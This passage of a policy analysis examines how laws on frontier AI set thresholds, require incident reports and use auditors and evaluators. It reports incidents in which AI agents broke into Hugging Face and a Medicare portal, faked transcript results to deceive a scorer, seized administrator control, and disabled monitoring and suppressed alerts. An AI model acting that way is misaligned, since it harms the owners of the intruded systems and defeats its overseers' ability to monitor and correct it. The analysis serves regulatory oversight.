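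Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can estimate which side of the line it falls on. The size is the number of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The data comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

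6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Meta's training run was almost four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's. Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A model's total parameter count alone does not determine whether the law applies, because many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token and the formula counts only those. For example, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time would need only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on the same text, which is below both thresholds.

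Governments count the operations used in training because they often learn of a model's dangerous abilities too late to regulate them directly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, by which time someone may have stolen it. Developers have to plan their computation in advance, so a duty can begin before training does. It would also apply to only a few companies, because few can afford training runs of this size. However, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always disclose the exact count, or even track it.

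Revenue is easier to check but a worse guide to danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train a frontier model and still count as a small developer in California. The state would receive its incident reports but not its summaries on internal use. A revenue threshold makes sense for paperwork that a small firm would struggle to produce, but less sense for duties to secure a dangerous model, since having few customers doesn't make a firm's model safer.

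### How a fixed line ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If it falls by a factor of f each year, a tenfold drop takes log 10 ÷ log f years. The table applies this formula to a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

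| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold drop | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer could reproduce that ability in a little over two years without crossing the EU's threshold. At the sixfold rate, it could do so in about 15 months. The estimates vary too widely for a legislature to write a schedule of reductions into the statute. It would do better to let a regulator change the threshold within limits and publish its reasons.

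People disagree about whether the compute threshold should rise or fall. Belfield says that governments intended it to rise, so that it would always cover only a few frontier systems. By his figures, GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, a model four years older, and with such growth a fixed threshold would soon cover ordinary products. *The Closing Window* argues that the threshold must fall as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A legislature that wants to supervise the leading companies should raise the threshold as they spend more, but one that wants to catch every model able to break into a company's network has to lower it, which will gradually bring in universities and small firms. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, as *The Closing Window* warns, no compute threshold would work.

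Developers can also start from someone else's model. In distillation, they train a small model on the output of a large one, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computation. Fine-tuning, which means further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). California adds later fine-tuning to the original total, but an extra 1% rarely takes a model over the state's threshold, even if the fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 explicitly covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

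### Computation spent while a model runs

A model can also do better when it uses more computation to answer, known as inference compute, for instance by reasoning longer or by making many attempts and keeping the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's threshold, the 2023 US order that President Trump revoked, and Britain's voluntary approach all leave out inference compute. He suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10²⁴ in one that works longer on each answer.

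A threshold on training computation misses what a user can achieve by running a model many times. Suppose a model with 405 billion parameters finds a working attack on a piece of software once in every hundred attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who makes 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success, and can recognise it because the attack works. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so 300 attempts of a million tokens each need roughly 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation that trained the model.

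*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes scoring a model by a weighted sum of the logarithms of its training computation and the computation it uses to answer. If the weights were equal, a model with a tenth of the training computation would get the same score when it used ten times as much to answer. This score describes ability better than training computation alone, but it is awkward as a legal test. The developer fixes the training computation once, whereas customers choose how long to run the model, and a person who downloads a model can run it for as long as they can pay for the electricity. A law could use the highest setting that the developer sells, but that would work only for models that companies run on their own computers, not for models that anyone can download.

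Monitoring inference would mean watching what customers do. Ansari notes that this affects privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. A company might run only a few very large training jobs a year, none containing a conversation with a customer, but it answers millions of requests a day. A legislator who wants to cover inference therefore has more reason to require tests at generous settings before release than to collect records of each use.

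### Models that never reach a customer

Many laws apply only once a company sells something, so they miss models that never go on sale, such as the research model in the July attack. In the EU, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover that model, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Ansari cites an analysis by Matteo Pistillo which finds that the Act covers AI systems in internal use with only narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the duties would operate there. A dispute between a company and a regulator over these questions could last longer than the model stayed in use.

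California's wording is clearer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that will pass the law's threshold, and the regular summaries cover internal use. But the report on each new model is due only when the company deploys it, so a model the company keeps internal may never get one.

The event that triggers a duty can change its start date by months. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 90 days, then uses it internally for four months before selling it. A duty that begins when training passes California's threshold starts on day 30. One that begins with internal use starts on day 90, and one that begins with the sale starts around day 210. Belfield would have developers notify the government before the run starts. This is a light duty if they must report only the planned size of the run and the security around it,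 since they have to decide both anyway.

### Duties triggered by dangerous abilities

A capability threshold applies duties to models that show a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. It is closer to what legislators care about than a count of training operations, and it does not go out of date when training becomes cheaper. It covers a distilled model that shows the ability but exempts a huge model that only translates poetry.

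The result of a capability test depends on how hard the tester tries and on the model's tools and safeguards. The model in the example above would probably fail a test that allowed one attempt and pass one that allowed 300. A developer that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to test less thoroughly. A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. A statute would therefore have to specify, or let a regulator specify, the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools and who runs the test. A threshold such as "capable of serious cyberattacks" is too vague for a company to know whether its model meets it.

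A test also covers only the dangers its designers had in mind. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for the power to halt large training runs, rejects capability tests as the main trigger, but it would use them to adjust the computing threshold over time. Security duties also have to begin before anyone knows a test's result. The July attack happened during such a test, so a law that required secure isolation only for models that had already passed one would have applied too late.

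### One law with several triggers

The table shows how each trigger would treat four systems.

| System | List of risky uses | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small program that ranks job applicants | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| Hiring tool built on a frontier model | Covered | The underlying model is covered | Covered if the model passes the test |
| Research agents used only by their developer | Usually missed | Covered if the law reaches internal use | Covered once someone has tested them |
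| Small model distilled from a frontier model | Covered only in a listed use | Usually missed | Covered if someone tests it |

No column covers all four, so a legislature that worries about both unfair decisions and loss of control needs more than one trigger. The EU already combines triggers to some extent. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and a developer whose model exceeds that threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. Ansari also regards training thresholds as a useful first screen that is not sufficient on its own.

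The triggers work best when the least intrusive duties come first. A developer planning a training run above the computing threshold would only have to give notice, maintain basic security and test the model. These duties make sense before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. If testing showed that it was dangerous, the state would have the specific reason that the proportionality test requires for closer supervision, including of internal use. The list of uses would apply separately to decisions about people's jobs, benefits and liberty, whatever the size of the model.

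A regulator can check whether the computing threshold is set correctly by testing a sample of models just below it every year, including distilled and freely downloadable ones. If some of them match the dangerous abilities of models above the threshold, it is too high or developers have found a way round it. If most models above the threshold can do only what a free model could do two years earlier, companies are paying for duties that add little safety. After a serious incident involving a system that no trigger covered, the legislature should ask which trigger would have covered it and what else that trigger would have covered.

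## Requiring companies to report incidents and risks

A company usually learns of problems with its own AI models before anyone else does. A reporting requirement gets some of that information to the state at a much lower cost than inspections. But the state then depends on what the company notices, how its lawyers interpret the statute, and whether its managers would rather risk a fine than admit a failure.

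California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote for the state's governor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law's first year, describes a division of labour in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims.

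### What California companies must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, when it brings in outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company decides what the framework says but must then follow it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

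The regular summaries on internal use depend on what a company chooses to assess, but any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be short, but it includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the model was in internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer can amend its first report, and members of the public can file reports too.

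The public sees very little of this because incident reports are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the governor and the Legislature a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. No count of the reports received so far appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have filed any.

A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the act sets no penalty if they don't. A million dollars is a small sum for a large developer. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day just to search its old records for misbehaving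 agents, so the maximum fine for one violation would pay for about two days of the search.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, requires much the same report. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers will have 72 hours to file it instead of 15 days, and that a new office inside the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists other differences. New York requires developers to register, exempts universities, and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state.

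The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most powerful models. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. This requirement will have little effect until the rules for high-risk systems start in December 2027.

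Developers of models with systemic risk already have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply, and OpenAI has signed it. A company has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates its report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

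| | California | New York | EU, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

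### How the laws define loss of control

The argument from uncontrollable risks is now part of California law. SB 53's findings list loss of control, along with hacking and biological attacks, as a way advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The act covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One of the causes it lists is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A developer in California therefore has to plan for an escape, although no escaped model has yet caused harm on that scale.

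The EU's code is more detailed. It requires signatories to always assess four risks, including loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its list of possible sources includes misalignment, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. The UN panel's definition is very similar.

These passages govern what companies must plan for. The definitions of an incident, which govern what they must report, are much narrower. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

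1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (its parameters), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

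Only the act's rule on deception applies before anyone is harmed. The act never defines loss of control, and an escape that injures nobody counts as an incident only if the damage is enormous. The AI Act also defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The argument that justified these laws was for oversight before harm occurs, yet most of their incident rules require a report only afterwards.

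New York nearly had a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of their controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced this with California's approach. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they include California's rule on deception. The change makes compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it leaves both with the same gap.

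### The July attack and the meaning of discovery

Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody has claimed a billion dollars in damage, so under SB 53 only the rule on deception could have made the attack reportable. The agents had faked some results in their transcripts to fool a scorer that they believed OpenAI was using. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the exercise to measure hacking, not deception. But the company could reply that the fakes were trivial, that the scorer did not exist, and that no real control failed. The state could answer that about 700 agents had joined an attack they recognised as unauthorised, which is surely relevant to catastrophic risk. Reasonable lawyers could disagree, and the company alone makes the first decision about whether to report.

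A later case fits the wording better. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Even so, the state would have to show both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

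If a law plainly covered agents that break out of their test environment, the reporting deadline would depend on which day counted as discovery. The table uses the warnings that OpenAI's staff received and four possible deadlines, including the 48 hours recently proposed for California.

| Possible date of discovery in 2026 | 48 hours | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees forbidden internet access | 28 May | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
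| 27 June: responders trace an alert to a test run | 29 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find an unauthorised administrator | 7 July | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: responders link the activity to Hugging Face | 22 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

Under any of the three shorter deadlines, a report on the June alert or the July server crash would have been due before the attack began on 11 July. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report on the June alert would have been due on the attack's second day. But if discovery means the day OpenAI understood what had happened, every deadline would have fallen after the damage was done, and OpenAI met them all by telling Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

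SB 53's reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", so the warnings in May and June, which came before the attack, would have started that deadline only if they were reportable in themselves. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack. Its caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. No court has yet tested the allegations.

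New York's deadline could have a similar weakness. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), written before the final amendment, describes a 72-hour deadline that starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a company can delay the start by investigating slowly. The legislature's original bill also started the clock when the developer learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. This rule is better because it is easier for an inspector to find out what staff knew on a given day than to prove when they drew a conclusion from it.

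### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research agency. It then got into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

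OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

Neither American law would have required a report, even if both had been in force. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the published accounts don't describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The EU's code mentions cyberattacks, but the breach happened outside the EU, and viewing unpublished statistics is hard to describe as serious harm. An AI agent could therefore break into a foreign government's computers without any of these laws clearly requiring a report.

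If New York's and California's laws had covered the breach, and OpenAI discovered it no earlier than 12 August, the earliest deadlines for reporting it would have been 15 August in New York and 27 August in California. OpenAI took 29 days to report it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports.

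A strict deadline would have fixed only part of the delay, because 54 of the 83 days between the break-in and the email had passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. Only better detection can shorten that period. When another agent hacked a system of the New South Wales government in the autumn, OpenAI gave notice within 48 hours. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon attributed this to the company now monitoring models in training in real time. A statute that sets a deadline should therefore also require companies to monitor their agents and keep the logs, since companies that monitor less will otherwise have fewer incidents to report.

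The case also shows a gap in who receives reports. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention victims or foreign governments. Even a perfect report to California might never have reached the Australian government. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might not have found the breach without the email, so a duty to notify the victim directly may be more useful than a duty to notify the state.

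### Reports that nobody reads

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42am in an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident's impact as "low". The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

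The staff were triaging a software flaw, and their "low" rating was fair for the data involved. But it did not reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government system without instructions to do so. A reporting form could include a direct question about whether an AI system acted outside its instructions, and every "yes" could go to someone who knows which follow-up questions to ask.

California could have the same problem. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the act sets no deadline, and the office may choose whether to review reports from the public. Singer and colleagues include how incident information is sorted among the choices that will shape the law for years. An office can use its own records to measure how long it takes to first read a report and how long it then takes to reach a decision. It can also test its response outside working hours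 by sending itself a realistic mock report on a Friday evening.

### What makes people report

Under-reporting is harder to detect, because a company that files no reports may have had no incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

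Counts from other sources provide a rough check on California's yearly incident summaries. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. If California's first summary lists only a handful of incidents, the most likely reason will be the narrow definition of an incident.

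To estimate how many incidents companies conceal, a regulator needs a second list, such as one of incidents that victims reported. Suppose companies report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The companies reported 12 of the victims' 30 incidents, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 100. The true total is probably higher, because both lists are more likely to miss small incidents than large ones.

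Subpoenas are a poor substitute for mandatory incident reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

The 2025 expert report proposed a registry of AI incidents and, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, compared it to the systems used in aviation and pharmaceuticals. A crash in December 1974 showed why aviation needed such a system. A TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national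 system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The US aviation regulator soon found that pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to it because it could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore collected the reports since 1976 and removed the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually escapes a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. They are useful for finding hazards but not for measuring how common they are, since pilots choose what to report.

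Part of aviation's reporting system carries over to AI. SB 53 collects reports only of disasters and near-disasters, whereas aviation's system relies mainly on reports of close calls. SB 53 also offers no leniency for prompt reporting, and a prompt report could help people suing the company. A legislature could reduce the penalty when a company reports its own violation within days, while leaving victims free to sue. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are only a few frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots. A summary that mentions an attack on a model-hosting platform would immediately identify OpenAI.

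### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees are the main check on a company that doesn't report incidents or risks. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a covered employee who reports, with reasonable cause, a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to address the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee monthly on the investigation, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

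If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to, say, her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This is a demanding standard, which should make a pretext hard to defend.

But SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who noticed the agents' message board in May might not qualify. Contractors and former employees are not covered either, though the experts who advised California's governor, Gavin Newsom, this autumn want to include them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's general whistleblower law still protects an employee who reports a breach of the law, but if the July attack was not reportable, keeping quiet about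 it may not have been a breach. New York's act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

### Writing a wider duty

Newsom has accepted that SB 53 requires too little. In September he told state agencies to work out how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reporting duty, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The experts' recommendations, released on 18 November, include cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces expanded incident reporting. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting".

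The reporting duty will be difficult to word. Requiring companies to report every unsanctioned action by an agent could overwhelm the office, since a large company might file hundreds of reports a day, nearly all of them trivial. A workable rule could instead cover three events that an engineer can recognise without guessing at catastrophic risk: an agent enters an outside system without permission, takes administrator control of the developer's own infrastructure, or disables its monitoring.

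That rule would have covered the server takeover that OpenAI's staff found on 5 July, the Medicare breach and the suppressed alerts in October. With a 48-hour deadline, the report on the takeover would have been due on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face. Companies could first send a notice of a few lines, then a full account after a month. Some notices would be false alarms, and the office would need enough staff to read them all.

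## Using outside auditors and evaluators to check companies

Even a wide reporting duty gives the state only the company's own account of what happened. If OpenAI had filed a report on the security alert of 27 June 2026, it would probably have described a minor problem, because the staff on call seem to have believed it was one. Outsiders with the same records might have made the same mistake, but they would not have been judging their own employer's work.

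A private auditor can compare a company's conduct with its promises, a government institute can test its models, an evaluator can work inside it for months, or outside experts can investigate after an incident. A legislator comparing these options should ask who pays the outsiders, what they may see and publish, and what happens when they disagree with the company.

### Private auditors in Illinois

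On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the first US state law to require audits of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it largely follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly audit for large developers. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as large, whichever is later. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was removed from the RAISE Act during months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

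The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and forbid notes or copies, which makes a critical finding harder to defend later.

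The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess whether the responsible managers have real authority. The company receives the report first, and within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions.

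The company does not have to accept a critical finding or follow the auditor's advice. The attorney general can sue it for breaking its own safety framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply to a company that skips the audit. For a firm with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, bad publicity would probably matter more than these penalties.

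The audit is also narrow, because the company wrote most of the rules it is checked against. Suppose a company promises in its framework that staff will review every security alert within five days. If they reviewed only 80% in time, the auditor would record a breach, but a company that promised nothing about alerts would pass. The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks and disclosures, not the separate section on incident reports. An auditor would check the company's procedure for handling incidents, because the framework has to describe one, but could approve the company without checking whether it had told the state about them.

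### California's voluntary system

California regulated AI auditors before requiring anyone to hire them. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reports. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks.

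*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these organisations. The agency must also decide when to suspend one, for example over a conflict of interest or lax cybersecurity. Companies may pay the organisations at market rates, again without tying the fee to the result. Each organisation must report every year on its own methods and funding, but the law does not specify what it may see at a company or publish about one, so the contract between them would settle that.

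SB 813 creates a voluntary framework, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A company's main reason to use it is that, if someone sues over harm an AI system caused, an audit that followed a state-identified standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. An earlier version would have created a state commission to write the audit standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, a state agency draws on existing standards and on working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

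Newsom has since told state agencies to fast-track both laws, according to Random Lengths News. The experts he convened want independent testing to become mandatory.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require an audit like the one in Illinois and add a stricter check for the biggest companies. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two tiers, measured over three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, including for internal use, so a company could not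 pass just by following a weak framework.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give verifiers access to records, staff and systems on request, and require them to disclose any material limit on that access. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not soften a finding before officials saw it. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

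The government would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the weakness and the company had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a good reason to record the weaknesses they find, but a cautious verifier might protect itself by warning about everything, which would make the serious findings hard to spot.

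The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. According to Legal 500, the Senate's 60-vote rule favours bipartisan bills. But the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit duties, while most Democratic proposals would let states go further than federal law. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before a model's release, which Illinois does not require.

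President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on 29 September. It also relies on auditors, though CityNews notes that it leaves room for later regulation. Until such regulation is in force, a company could choose a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one without breaking any law.

### Government testing institutes

Companies cannot pressure government testers by threatening to take their business elsewhere, because taxpayers fund the testing. Government testers can also use classified knowledge, for example about weapons, that few private auditors have. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models before and after release, but British law does not require companies to share models before release. The institute therefore relies on voluntary agreements with companies for access and for permission to publish details.

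The EU's AI Act gives officials more power by letting the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. A company that refuses access risks the same maximum fine as one that fails to report a serious incident, and can challenge the fine in court. The power is useful only if the office can hire people able to test the models, but AI companies pay such people far more than governments do.

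### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside body but has lasting, employee-level access to a company. An evaluator with that access could have read the June alert the day it came in, whereas a yearly auditor might not have seen it until months after the attack.

Companies have tried shorter versions. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR does not take payment from companies for such assessments, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

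In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. According to its published updates, METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, in October and November, and one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

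This is useful work, but Anthropic had allowed a similar three-week exercise in March, well before the pledges. METR's list up to 5 November shows no lasting placement at either company, although other organisations may have people there. A congressional committee could find out by asking each company how many evaluators it has, when they started, which systems they can open without permission, and who can end their access.

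METR has criticised a company that gave it access. In February 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that the company's report does not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. No law required Anthropic to respond. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) cites as a parallel, is better in this respect because it gives a very large online platform one month to explain how it will carry out its auditor's recommendations or why it will not.

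The main danger of embedding evaluators in companies is that they come to see problems as the companies do. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, has traditionally moved them after at most seven years. Evaluators with wide access are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

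### Investigations after an incident

The outside review of the July attack shows how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. It invited the three researchers back on 5 August to clarify how it had compiled the data, and again on 15 August to give them a fuller set. Until the third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually the main coordinator's.

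The researchers worked from the agents' transcripts and messages, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not confirm its claims. Their data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity.

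OpenAI could redact non-public information from the public report. It also limited verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, although the researchers' private report had contained more than 100. As a safeguard, the researchers opened the public report with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, apart from cases marked in the text. Such a statement is a clever device because it lets researchers object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

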